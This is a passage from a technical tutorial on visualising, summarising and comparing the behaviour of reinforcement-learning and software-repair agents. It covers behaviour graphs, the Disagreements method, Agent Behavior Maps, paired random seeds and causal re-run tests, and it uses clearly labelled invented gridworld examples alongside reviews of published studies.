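Suppose the clusters in the invented grid match what the agent does, and the analyst gives blue-door and red-door episodes separate start nodes.

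| Invented episodes | Start | Behaviours in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | blue | collect key in near room, go to goal | success |
| 20 | blue | visit far room, collect key in near room, go to goal | success |
| 5 | red | visit far room, go to goal | success |
| 15 | red | circle | failure |

In the five red-door successes, the agent picks up the key during its visit to the far room. The arrow from the red start to circling has a probability of 15/20, or 0.75. The detours appear as the arrow from visiting the far room to collecting a key in the near room, which has a probability of 20/25, or 0.8.

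Merging repeats also discards information. Circling for ten steps looks the same as circling for 40, unless the analyst stores each segment's length. Because the arrow probabilities are calculated from transition counts, one repetitive episode can dominate them. Suppose ten episodes visit behaviour X. Nine succeed immediately afterwards, while the tenth switches from X to Y and back nine times before succeeding. The arrow from X to Y then has a probability of 9/19, or 0.47, although only one episode in ten visited Y. The success rate doesn't have this problem because each episode counts once.

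As with clusters, a node's low success rate does not mean that behaviour caused the failures. Bauer and colleagues recommend looking at whole paths because the mistake may come well before the last behaviour.

### Paths that never happened

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along its arrows. This can go badly wrong. In another invented recording, 50 episodes go through behaviour A, then C, and succeed. The other 50 go through B, then C, and fail. Half the episodes start with A, A always leads to C, and C leads to failure half the time. The graph therefore gives this probability for the path A, C, failure:

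0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

A reader who multiplies the probabilities would expect 25 such episodes in 100, but there were none. Multiplying them assumes that what happens next depends only on the current behaviour, which is known as the Markov assumption. Here, what follows behaviour C depends on what came before it. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear whether the assumption holds.

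In this case the success rates reveal the false path, because A's rate of 100% contradicts a path from A to failure. In the grid they don't. The path from the red start to the far room and then to a key in the near room has a probability of 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.04, although red-door episodes never have a key in the near room. This happens because one node combines visits where the agent finds a key with visits where it doesn't. Splitting that node by whether the agent leaves with the key would remove the false path.

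A prefix tree avoids the problem without needing a better clustering. Each node stands for everything the agent has done so far, so "A, then C" and "B, then C" are separate nodes, with success rates of 100% and 0%. The probability of a path is the number of episodes that followed it divided by the total number of episodes. The path A, C, failure does not appear because no episode followed it.

A tree can be much larger than a graph. A graph with ten behaviours has 13 nodes, including the start and the two outcomes, however many episodes it summarises. With ten behaviours and no immediate repeats, there are 10 × 9⁴ = 65,610 possible sequences of five, so a tree of a hundred episodes can have up to 100 different branches. A clustering error also disrupts a tree more, because assigning one window in the middle of an episode to the wrong cluster moves the rest of that episode to a separate branch.

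Each branch therefore contains fewer episodes. If a branch has three episodes and all succeeded, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 100%. Bauer and colleagues hide branches with a probability below 2% by default. With 60 episodes, this hides every path that only one episode followed, which could include the unusual failure an analyst is looking for. The analyst should list the hidden episodes separately.

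Someone who prefers the compact graph can keep it and label each highlighted path with its calculated probability and the number of episodes that followed it. A large difference between that probability and the share of episodes that followed the path is a sign that the graph has merged situations with different histories.

### How accurate the segments are

Bauer and colleagues compared three kinds of embedding on three real robot tasks. They used the moments when the gripper opened or closed to estimate where each part of a task began and ended. A predicted segment counted as correct only if it overlapped a true one for at least 75% of the total time covered by the two. The F1 score combines the share of predicted segments that were correct with the share of true segments that were found, and a perfect score is 1.

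| Embedding | No projection | PCA | UMAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.160 | 0.226 |
| Robot's own position readings | 0.093 | 0.120 | 0.182 | 0.132 |
| DINOv3, a general image network | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.169 | 0.113 |

Policy embeddings scored best on average, but 0.226 is still low. The researchers judged the graphs made from policy embeddings with UMAP the easiest to read, yet UMAP gave the least accurate segments for those embeddings. Results varied widely between the three tasks, so the ranking of projections is uncertain. Because a graph can be easy to read even when its segments are inaccurate, an analyst should also build one without a projection and check whether its main paths are the same.

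The strict overlap rule may make the clusters look worse than they are. On 43 sets of robot recordings, Bauer and colleagues used the clusters to estimate progress through each successful episode. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the true order of the steps, compared with 0.769 for a neural network trained on the same embeddings. The clusters evidently follow the order of a task, but clusters of sliding windows can be little more than blocks of time, which would also do well on this test.

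### Comparing graphs with videos

In the user study, 18 people analysed 60 episodes from each of three robot tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. They had to decide which additional demonstrations would most improve the policy. For the first two tasks, each person used either a behaviour graph or a video browser, which showed six episodes at a time and could filter them by success or failure. For the third, they could use either tool, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph.

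For each option, the researchers had already collected 30 demonstrations, retrained the policy and measured its success rate. They could therefore score each decision by its regret, the gap in success rate between the best option and the chosen one. The table shows the estimated effect of using the graph instead of the videos.

| Measure | Difference with the graph | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
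| Perceived time demand (0–100) | −26.1 | −38.4 to −14.0 |
| Perceived effort (0–100) | −22.9 | −37.7 to −7.8 |
| Confidence in the decision (0–100) | +2.5 | −9.8 to +15.5 |
| Regret (percentage points) | +0.9 | −6.1 to +8.5 |

The graph clearly made the work feel less demanding. Bauer and colleagues also describe the analysis as faster, but they asked people to rate how rushed they felt rather than timing them. Clicking a node or arrow in their graphs plays the matching videos from that moment, so part of the benefit may come from sorting the videos by behaviour.

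The paper concludes that the graph loses a negligible amount of information. The interval for regret is too wide to support this, because it is consistent with decisions that lower the success rate by 8.5 points. Regret was also a weak test in the cooking task, where none of the options made a significant difference to the policy.

In the table-setting task, the training data had no demonstrations with the milk carton in the leftmost position, and only adding demonstrations with the carton on the left improved the policy. This is evidence that missing data contributed to the failures, but it comes from retraining. A graph of the original episodes could only have suggested what to try.

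### Graphs built from features

Researchers drew graphs of policies well before this, often from named features instead of embeddings. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced abstract policy graphs, in which each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike. Their program first groups states by the action the policy takes. It then repeatedly splits a group on whichever yes-or-no feature has the greatest importance for the estimated value:

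importance = (average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with the feature. Suppose the agent carries the key in half the states in a group, and those states have an average value of 0.8, while the other half average 0.4. The importance is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2, and the program uses its absolute value, 0.2. If the agent carried the key in only 1% of the states, the absolute value would fall to 0.04. Rare situations can therefore stay hidden inside a larger group even when they matter a great deal.

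Splitting stops when no feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold. Unlike a cluster of embeddings, each node then has an exact definition, such as "moves forward, carrying the key, door closed". But when two features always occur together, like the red door and the distant key, the definition may name the wrong one.

These graphs also rely on the Markov assumption. Topin and Veloso tested its effect by comparing the graph's predictions of future actions with the true probabilities in an artificial manufacturing task with 15 yes-or-no features. The predictions were consistently correct when the task had no randomness. With randomness, they became gradually less accurate the further ahead they went. The method handles only policies that always take the same action in the same state, so it can't be applied to the invented agent. The 2019 work did not include a user study.

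A later study suggests that people struggle to read such graphs without words. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) present CAPS, which clusters up to 500 recorded steps and then labels the nodes. The user supplies simple descriptions, such as "moving right slowly", and a rule for when each applies. A node's label includes the descriptions that are true of a large enough share of its states.

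In one test, 163 online workers saw an image from Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Most also saw one of three graphs. These workers picked the node that matched the image, learned which node was correct, and then predicted the car's next action.

| Graph shown | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's method | 3% | 28% | 3% |
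| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The nodes in the Topin and Veloso graph had no descriptions, so people had little information for matching a node to a picture. The methods also group states differently, so the gap in results can't be attributed to the labels alone. Adding the same kind of labels to all three graphs would give a fairer comparison. The test covers only the next action, so it does not show whether people understood how whole episodes differ.

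### Simpler displays for non-experts

A graph of many episodes can show too much for someone who only wants to follow one. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) reduces each Atari game to a few key images. A neural network compresses the game images into embeddings, and a program clusters those that are close in both appearance and time. The network then generates one image from the middle of each cluster. These images are not copied from the recording, so they may show a moment that never occurred.

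Nine people with a computer science background, but no expertise in reinforcement learning, had to match an animation to one of six agents' games, both with the key images and with full animations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two in any of the five games, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Participants used a row of images in time order more than a map that joined the images with arrows. Takagi and colleagues suggest a branching tree as an improvement, which would clearly show the time order and also show where games diverge.

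### Summaries for teams of agents

Graphs grow quickly for teams of agents because each node has to describe every agent. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), a search-and-rescue task with three robots produced a graph of 63 states and 577 transitions, even after the researchers reduced each state to a few features. They therefore showed people only the most probable path, as a chart of which robots completed each task and in what order.

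In a study, 116 participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the most probable path. They had to identify, for instance, which robots were needed to remove an obstacle, which the charts show directly. Both displays leave out all variation between episodes. The most probable path may also be one that no episode followed. Every arrow comes from a transition that occurred, but in the example with A, B and C, all four paths have a probability of 0.25, and two of them never happened.

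When each agent acts on its own policy and its own limited view, drawing a separate graph for each can also mislead. Suppose two robots can each rescue a victim or fight a fire. In 40% of episodes, robot 1 rescues while robot 2 fights the fire. In another 40% they swap, and in 20% both rescue. Each robot rescues in 60% of episodes, so highlighting each one's most likely behaviour would suggest that both usually rescue in the same episode, when they do so only 20% of the time.

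*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) instead draws one diagram per episode. The nodes are completed tasks, labelled with the agents involved, and an arrow connects two tasks only if the recordings show which came first. The paper also tested summaries that present the three most frequent plans as tables and ordering rules, along with how often each plan occurred. With these summaries, 20 participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 for separate policy graphs placed side by side.

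The new diagrams are far smaller than the policy graphs, but each covers only one episode. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents, each diagram had 8 nodes, while the policy graphs had 534 and covered 100 episodes. The diagrams for those 100 episodes were all different, so showing every episode would take 800 nodes. Picking out the most frequent plan would also be meaningless, since each occurred once.

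### Graphectory and software agents

Agents that repair software act through commands, so a program can build a graph without clustering embeddings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call their graph Graphectory in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. Each distinct command, including the file or text it applies to, becomes one node. If the agent repeats a command, the arrow returns to the existing node and forms a loop. Other arrows show how the agent moved between folders, files and parts of files.

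Graphectory also sorts commands into three phases, which are localisation (L, finding the fault), patching (P) and validation (V). One agent repaired a fault with the sequence L₅P₅LPV, meaning five localisation steps, five patching steps, then one step of each phase. The same agent with a different language model also repaired it, with L₆P, but ran no tests, so the second run gave no evidence that the repair worked.

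Across 4,000 runs, successful repairs typically went from localisation to patching to validation, while failed ones had more repetition. The labelling rules partly produce this order. A test run counts as localisation before the first edit and as validation after it, so validation can hardly come before patching. The last phase is more informative, since successful runs almost always ended in validation, whereas failed ones often ended in localisation or patching. Larger graphs also usually indicated failure, except with Claude Sonnet 4, which tested its repairs repeatedly even when they worked.

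*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) makes these graphs interactive. The raw logs average 35,664 lines per run, and the graphs average about 35 nodes. The viewer also combines many runs in a Sankey diagram, whose bands show how many runs moved from one phase to the next at each point. Runs that reach the same phase at the same point merge, so a reader who follows the bands can still trace a path that no single run took.

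Five people answered questions that required finding runs with particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They answered 84% correctly with the viewer and 8% with a command-line tool. Jyu and colleagues note that everyone used the command-line tool first and that the tasks may have favoured visual search. Someone could have answered most of these questions with a short script, so the study doesn't show that the viewer helps people understand why runs differ.

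Liu and colleagues intervened while agents worked. When their program detected a long loop or a skipped phase, it sent the agent a warning and sometimes undid its last action. They tried this on 86 problems where earlier runs had repeatedly gone wrong in these ways, and the share of problems solved rose by 11.9% on average. Because the program changed the runs, this result is better evidence about causes than a count of loops. But the warnings also contained advice, such as to run tests that reproduce the fault, which could have helped even if the loops were harmless. Sending other runs an equally long message without advice would help show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

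## Comparing two agents

A behaviour graph or a set of clips shows how one agent behaved in the situations it encountered. Comparing two such summaries can therefore confuse differences between the agents with differences between their situations. To separate the two, an analyst has to control either where both agents start or which states they face.

### Why separate summaries compare badly

Suppose we train a second agent, B, for the invented grid and compare it with the original agent, now called A. One clip shows A circling near a red door, and another shows B walking through a blue door to the goal. A never circles when the door is blue, so the difference may come entirely from the doors. Even if both agents start in the same place, the first time they act differently they end up in different states, and they face different decisions from then on.

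*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a further problem with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks each agent's clips using that agent's own Q-values. Two good agents may rank the same moments as most important and act identically in them, so their summaries look alike even if their policies differ elsewhere. If the summaries cover different parts of the game, viewers can't tell what either agent would have done in the situations shown for the other. A joint map such as VISITOR's doesn't show this either, since it shows only where each agent went.

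### Same starts or same states

| Design | What the agents share | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired episodes | starting states and random seeds | differences in return, length and route over whole episodes | which decision made the difference |
| Shared states | every state in which the analyst looks up their actions | differences in the choice of action | the consequences of that choice |

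In paired episodes, each start gives one result for A and one for B, and the analyst averages the differences. Over n starts, the variance of this average is

[ Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ] ÷ n

The covariance is positive if starts that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other. Suppose A and B run from the same 100 starts, and A fails in 15 while B fails in five. Both agents fail in four starts, only A fails in 11, and only B fails in one. The difference in failure rates is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 16.5. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to about 1.8 to 18.2.

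The gain from pairing seeds can be much larger. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compares simulated tax policies with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. Under one training objective, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero. The seeds also set the randomness in training, so the result concerns two ways of training rather than two finished agents.

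Pairing is less precise than using separate seeds if the covariance is negative. *DC-Ada* (2026), which uses shared randomness to test small changes to robot controllers, notes that the covariance is typically positive while the two trajectories stay similar. Pairing may therefore add little precision when the agents are very different, although it still ensures that neither gets easier starts.

Two agents run with the same seed may still face different random events once their behaviour diverges. Suppose the door in the grid sometimes jams, and the simulator takes the next random number from a fixed list at every step. If B reaches the door two steps after A, a different number determines the outcome, and the door may jam for only one of them.

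Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, ties each random draw to an event, such as the second use of a particular tool on a particular record. Two runs then get the same draw for the same event, whatever else they did before it. The results can still differ, because an earlier action may have changed the record. Sakib applied the method to runs of one language-model agent during training, but it would also work for two agents.

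If the environment accounts for a share λ of the variance in an agent's results, using the same random draws for the environment in two runs of that agent reduces the variance of the difference between them by the same share. For agent A, the kind of start accounts for 71% of the variance in failure, so comparing runs from the same kind of start reduces the variance of the difference by 71%.

### Agreeing on 95% of steps

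The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of shared states in which both agents would take the same action. For example, an analyst could take two successful episodes of B, with 40 steps in total, and look up A's most probable action at each step.

| Invented steps from B's episodes | Steps | A would act the same | Result of A's different action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue door, short route | 12 | 11 | A turns round to the right instead of the left and still succeeds in 12 steps |
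| Red door, mouth of the passage | 1 | 0 | A goes past, circles and fails |
| Red door, all other steps | 27 | 27 | none |
| Total | 40 | 38 (95%) | one of the two episodes ends differently |

The agents choose the same action in 95% of steps but reach the same outcome in only half of the episodes. Step-level agreement weights every step equally, so a disagreement that causes failure counts no more than a harmless one.

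The agreement rate also depends on whose states the analyst uses. From the same two starts, A would take 12 steps with the blue door and 50 with the red one, most of them circling. If B would choose the same action as A in 11 of the 12 states and 15 of the 50, the agreement rate in A's states is 26 out of 62, or 42%. A report should therefore give the rate in each agent's states.

Even a low rate of disagreement per step also adds up over an episode. If two agents had an independent 5% chance of disagreeing at each step, they would agree throughout 54% of 12-step episodes but only 8% of 50-step episodes. Many of these disagreements might not matter, so the next task is to find the ones that do.

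### How Disagreements finds the differences

Amitai and Amir's method, Disagreements, looks up both agents' actions in the same states and then follows each agent for a few steps. One agent, the leader, plays the game. The other is the disagreer. With the settings from their Frogger study, the method works as follows:

1. The leader plays ten episodes, always taking the action with its highest Q-value.
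2. At each step, the program looks up the action that the disagreer would take in the same state.
3. If the actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the disagreer play on from there for five steps.
4. The program restores the saved state, and the leader continues its episode until the next disagreement.
5. After the last episode, the program ranks the disagreements by the difference in estimated value between the two agents' final states.
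6. It removes near-duplicates and shows the top five as clips of ten states, with both agents on screen at once.

The ranking formula is

importance = | V(leader's final state) − V(disagreer's final state) |, where V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)

V_L and V_D are the highest Q-values that the leader and the disagreer give to a state. The program first divides each agent's Q-values by that agent's largest absolute Q-value, so both agents' values lie between −1 and 1. This makes the values easier to combine, but one extreme Q-value would shrink all the others from the same agent and reduce that agent's influence on the ranking.

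Amitai and Amir also considered ranking disagreements by how strongly each agent preferred its own action. They point out that two agents can disagree strongly and still reach the same state a few steps later, in which case the disagreement has almost no effect on the rest of the episode.

### Whose values and whose states

Adding the two agents' values can hide a disagreement that matters, as this invented example shows.

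| Invented disagreement | A's final state (A's value + B's value) | B's final state (A's value + B's value) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth of the passage | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Locked door | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0 |

At the locked door, each agent gives its own final state a much higher value than the other agent's, but the two preferences cancel out. With A's values alone, the passage would score 0.1 and the door 0.5, which reverses the ranking. With B's values alone, the passage would score 0.7 and the door 0.5.

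If both agents have the same reward, an analyst can run both continuations to the end and compare the actual returns instead of relying on either agent's estimates. This takes longer, especially if the policies are random and each continuation needs repeating, but it would also capture consequences that appear after more than five steps, such as an agent circling until the episode reaches its limit.

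The choice of leader matters because the program checks for disagreements only in states that the leader visits. If A leads and circles in the near room, the clips show what B would do there, but not how B behaves deep in the far room. Swapping the roles reveals much of the missing behaviour, so participants in the study saw two videos, one with each agent as leader.

The method also assumes that each agent always takes its highest-valued action. A chooses at random, and if going past the passage is its most probable action there, removing the randomness would make it fail from every red-door start instead of 75% of them. For such policies, it is better to compare probabilities:

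difference in a state = ½ × Σ |π_A(a|s) − π_B(a|s)|

If agent A turns left with probability 0.51 and agent B with probability 0.49, and both otherwise turn right, their most probable actions differ, but their probabilities of turning left differ by only 0.02. If those probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.51, turning left is the most probable action for both agents, but the probabilities differ by 0.48.

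### Comparing Disagreements with HIGHLIGHTS

In the Frogger study, 74 people watched videos of pairs of agents and chose the better player. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video for each agent, and the other saw the two Disagreements videos. The table gives the increase in the share of people who chose correctly, taken from the reported effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations). These equal the difference between the two groups' success rates when answers can only be right or wrong.

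| Agents compared | Average game scores | Increase with Disagreements (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited-vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 |
| Expert and mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 |
| Limited-vision and mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but satisfaction with the videos and confidence in correct answers did not differ significantly. Several people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS videos thought the expert was indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect this impression came from a single clip in which the frog jumps back and forth between logs.

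The two groups' videos differed in how they presented the agents as well as in how the program chose the clips. Only the Disagreements videos showed both agents together, continuing from the same state, which might help viewers compare them regardless of which states the program selected. Showing both agents' continuations from the HIGHLIGHTS states would separate the effect of presentation from the effect of state selection.

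In a second study, 45 people judged how agents differed rather than which was better. They watched simulated drivers with different rewards, for example for speed or for keeping away from other cars, and said which driver showed more of a given trait. Disagreements did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of drivers (p = 0.014), mostly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one driver happened to show it in the bottom lane. For the other pair, Disagreements did worse on one question, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In some of the Disagreements clips of that pair, one driver had an empty lane and drove faster, which made it seem less careful about keeping its distance. Differences in the agents' surroundings after they diverge can therefore still mislead viewers.

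### When rules overlap but actions don't

Another way to compare agents is to extract simple rules from their episodes and count how many they share. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested whether shared rules mean similar behaviour. Liu trained eight agents from different seeds to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, then divided each of the four numbers in the state into four ranges, giving 256 cells. Each rule paired a cell with an action, and Liu kept it only if the agent had taken that action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits.

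The average overlap between two agents' rule sets was 0.56, measured as the number of shared rules divided by the number of distinct rules across the two sets. Liu examined one pair of agents more closely, whose rule sets had an overlap of 0.58 and gave the same action in all 77 cells for which both had a rule. But on 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own episodes, the two agents chose the same action only 51.38% of the time. Always guessing the more common action in each half would have been right 51.32% of the time.

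Each agent hardly varied its action in the other's states. The first agent chose the same action in 4,994 of the 5,000 states from the second agent's episodes, and the second chose the other action in all 5,000 states from the first agent's episodes. In its own states, each agent split its choices almost evenly between the two actions. In the test episodes, one agent kept the pole up for the full 500 steps, while the other averaged 131 steps.

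The coarse cells probably explain part of the mismatch, as Liu acknowledges, because two agents can share a rule for a cell and still act differently in most of the states inside it. The rules also came from training, when the policies were changing and choosing actions at random, whereas the agreement test used the finished policies. The result shows that measuring a high rule overlap can't replace comparing both agents' actions in the same states. It covers only one pair of agents on one task, so it doesn't show that rule overlap is always uninformative.

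### Placing agents on a map without running them

To compare 100 agents in pairs, Disagreements would need 4,950 comparisons, each with both agents taking a turn as leader. Agent Behavior Maps avoid this by scoring every agent once on the same recorded trajectories. Fujikawa and colleagues developed them for language-model agents. At each recorded step, the program gives an agent the history so far and calculates the log of the probability that it would take the recorded action, ℓ. It then subtracts the agent's average ℓ over all the steps. The resulting list of numbers gives the agent's position on the map, and the squared distance between two agents is

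D² = average over all steps of [ (ℓ_A − mean ℓ_A) − (ℓ_B − mean ℓ_B) ]²

The distance is meant to estimate how differently the agents would behave if they ran. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their trajectory distributions:

KL(A‖B) = E_A[ Σ log( π_A(a|h) ÷ π_B(a|h) ) ]

Here h is the history before each action, and E_A is the average over trajectories that A produces. The environment's probabilities cancel because both agents face the same environment. For similar agents, the divergence is approximately half the average number of steps times D².

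Suppose agent A turns left or right with equal probability in a one-step task, and the recordings come from A. If agent B turns left with probability 0.55, the true divergence and the estimate are both 0.0050. If B turns left with probability 0.95, the true divergence is 0.83 but the estimate is 1.08.

The error is small only under certain conditions:

- **The policies must be similar.** In every history that occurs, both agents must give similar probabilities to each action. A policy that always takes one action gives the others a probability of zero, and the log of zero is undefined.
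- **The recordings must resemble what both agents would do.** If no recorded episode enters the far room, the map can't show how A and B differ there.
- **The agents' average log-probabilities must be close.** If A gives every recorded action a probability of 0.9 and B gives each one 0.45, subtracting the averages makes the distance 0, although B would usually choose something else.

There must also be enough recordings, but adding more reduces only the sampling error.

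Fujikawa and colleagues tested the estimate on eight models in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, by running the models and calculating the divergence directly. Across the 28 pairs, the rank correlation between the estimated and measured divergence was 0.95. The estimates were too high by a median factor of 7.5, which hardly changed between 100 and 3,200 reference trajectories. The map is therefore a good guide to which agents are most alike, but not to how large the differences are.

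They then mapped 100 models, using 500 ALFWorld trajectories from just two of the models, and predicted each model's success rate from the success rates of its nearest neighbours. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates.

| Prediction from | ALFWorld | TextWorld (text adventures) | BFCL (function calling) | MiniWoB++ (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
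| Neighbours on the map | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The map worked best on the kind of task that supplied its trajectories. On web pages, it worked much worse than model size. Models close together on the map also acted alike. In ALFWorld, the action sequences of a model and its five nearest neighbours were 0.88 standard deviations closer than those of other pairs. The difference was 0.65 for the five models with the most similar success rates and 0.40 for the five most similar in size. The similarity between neighbours on the map faded by about the 30th neighbour.

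The method needs the probability of any given action, which many commercial language models don't provide. A small policy network usually does, so an analyst could apply the same calculation to A and B. More seriously, each model ran each task only once, so the study doesn't show how differences between neighbours compare with differences between two runs of the same model.

### Is the difference larger than an agent's own variation?

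Two runs of the same random agent also differ, so a distance between A and B means little without this comparison. The following procedure works with success, episode length or any of the distances between trajectories:

1. Choose the measure and the starting states before looking at the results.
2. From each start, record several episodes of each agent, with new random draws for its actions each time.
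3. For each start, calculate the average difference between two episodes of A, between two episodes of B, and between one episode of A and one of B.
4. Calculate the excess, which is the A–B difference minus the average of the A–A and B–B differences, and average it over all starts.
5. Shuffle the labels A and B among the episodes from each start and recalculate the excess. Repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the agents' own variation is an unlikely explanation.
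6. Resample the starts, keeping all the episodes from each start together, to get an interval for the excess.

In the invented grid, agent A succeeds from 25% of red-door starts. Suppose agent B succeeds from 75%, and that all red-door starts are equally hard for a given agent.

| Two invented episodes from the same red-door start | Chance that one succeeds and the other fails |
|---|---|
| A and A | 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% |
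| B and B | 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% |
| A and B | 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% |

The excess is 25 percentage points. Someone who saw only that A and B ended differently in 62.5% of pairs would greatly overestimate the difference between them. If the agents and the environment were deterministic after the start, the A–A and B–B differences would be 0. Any A–B difference would then be a real difference between the agents for that start, and we would only need to find out how many starts show one.

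A clear difference can still depend on which agent the analyst picks for comparison. Liu combined the rules of all eight pole-balancing agents into one policy and tested it on the same 100 starts as the individual agents. The combined policy scored 42 points more than the agent with the best training return (95% interval 24 to 62), but 294 points less than the agents that did best in the test (95% interval 278 to 309).

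Comparing training methods still requires several agents from each method. In Sharma's simulation, adding a basic income with the seed fixed typically had less than 15% as much effect on average economic output as changing the seed. Comparing one agent trained with the basic income to one trained without it, from different seeds, would therefore have mostly measured the effect of the seeds.

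## Testing what caused a behaviour by re-running episodes

In the 100 invented episodes, the red door and the distant key always occur together, so the recordings can't show which one causes the circling. To find out, an analyst has to re-run the agent with the red door but no distant key, and with the distant key but no red door.

### Separating the red door from the distant key

Suppose an analyst runs 20 new episodes of each combination. The table shows what each suspected cause predicts, followed by the invented results.

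| Suspected cause | Red door, far key | Blue door, far key | Red door, near key | Blue door, near key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red door alone | many failures | few | many | few |
| Far key alone | many | many | few | few |
| Only both together | many | few | few | few |
| **Failures in 20 episodes** | **15** | **14** | **0** | **0** |

The results are consistent only with the far key as the cause of the failures. The agent fails in 29 of 40 episodes when the key is in the far room and in none when it is in the near room. A blue door does not prevent the failures, and a red door does not cause them when the key is near.

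The test does not rule out a sizeable effect of colour in either direction. When the key is far away, the failure rate is 5 percentage points higher for red doors, with a 95% interval of about −22 to +31 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 1,250 episodes for each colour.

"Far key" also combines three conditions, because a key in the far room is out of view at the start, lies beyond a passage and requires a longer route. The analyst could separate the first condition from the other two by hiding a key behind a wall in the near room. If the agent still circles, then having the key out of view is enough to cause circling, even when the key is close. Neither test would show how the network or its training contributes to the behaviour.

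### How to run the test

1. **Write down the rival causes and what each predicts.** If two causes predict the same results, the test can't separate them.
2. **Restore the saved state and re-run it unchanged.** If the episode doesn't repeat exactly, something is missing from the saved state, such as the random-number generator or the agent's memory.
3. **Change one factor.** Door colour should change at the start of the episode. If it changes at step 20, the agent's memory may still hold the old colour.
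4. **Add a control change that shouldn't matter**, such as recolouring a distant wall. If this also causes circling, the agent may be reacting to any unfamiliar image.
5. **Use the same list of random seeds for every condition.** A single seed would test only one run, so the list should be long.
6. **Compare the rates.** Count circling with the same rule in every condition, and report an interval for each difference.

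### Why the same seed can stop matching

As when comparing two agents, runs that share a seed can have different random events once they diverge. The change can then seem to affect unrelated things.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated epidemic. The first random number determines whether person 1 gets infected. If so, the second sets the length of the incubation period, and the third determines whether person 2 gets infected. Vaccinating person 1 can prevent the first infection. The program then skips the incubation draw and uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. This can change whether person 2 gets infected, although nothing in the model connects the two people.

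The average over many seeds is still valid, because each condition still receives properly random numbers. Only the run-by-run comparison fails. In the invented test, suppose the red-door and blue-door episodes with a far key use the same 20 seeds. Two quite different patterns would give the same totals of 15 and 14 failures:

| Invented outcome for each seed | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
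| Fails with either colour | 14 | 9 |
| Fails only with a red door | 1 | 6 |
| Fails only with a blue door | 0 | 5 |
| Succeeds with either colour | 5 | 0 |

Colour changes the outcome for one seed in the first pattern and seems to change it for 11 seeds in the second. But mismatched random numbers could produce the second pattern even if colour had no effect.

The remedy is to tie each random number to an event, as Sakib did for language-model agents. Buffalo and colleagues stress that someone must decide what counts as the same event. In the invented grid, the program could tie a number to step 12 or to the agent's second visit to the mouth of the passage. Once two runs diverge, these choices give different comparisons, and neither is wrong. A simple check is to add a random draw whose result the program never uses. If the outcome changes, the matching has failed, but an unchanged outcome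 doesn't prove that it works.

Proper matching can greatly reduce the amount of computing needed. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) report that some of their health simulations needed less than a tenth as many runs for the same precision. The reduction for a reinforcement learning agent will depend on how long the paired episodes stay similar.

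### When recordings point to the wrong cause

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a report from DeepMind, treat an episode as a chain of calculations. If w is the state of the world, o the observation, m the agent's memory, a the action and ω the random seed, then at each step t:

- wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
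- aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

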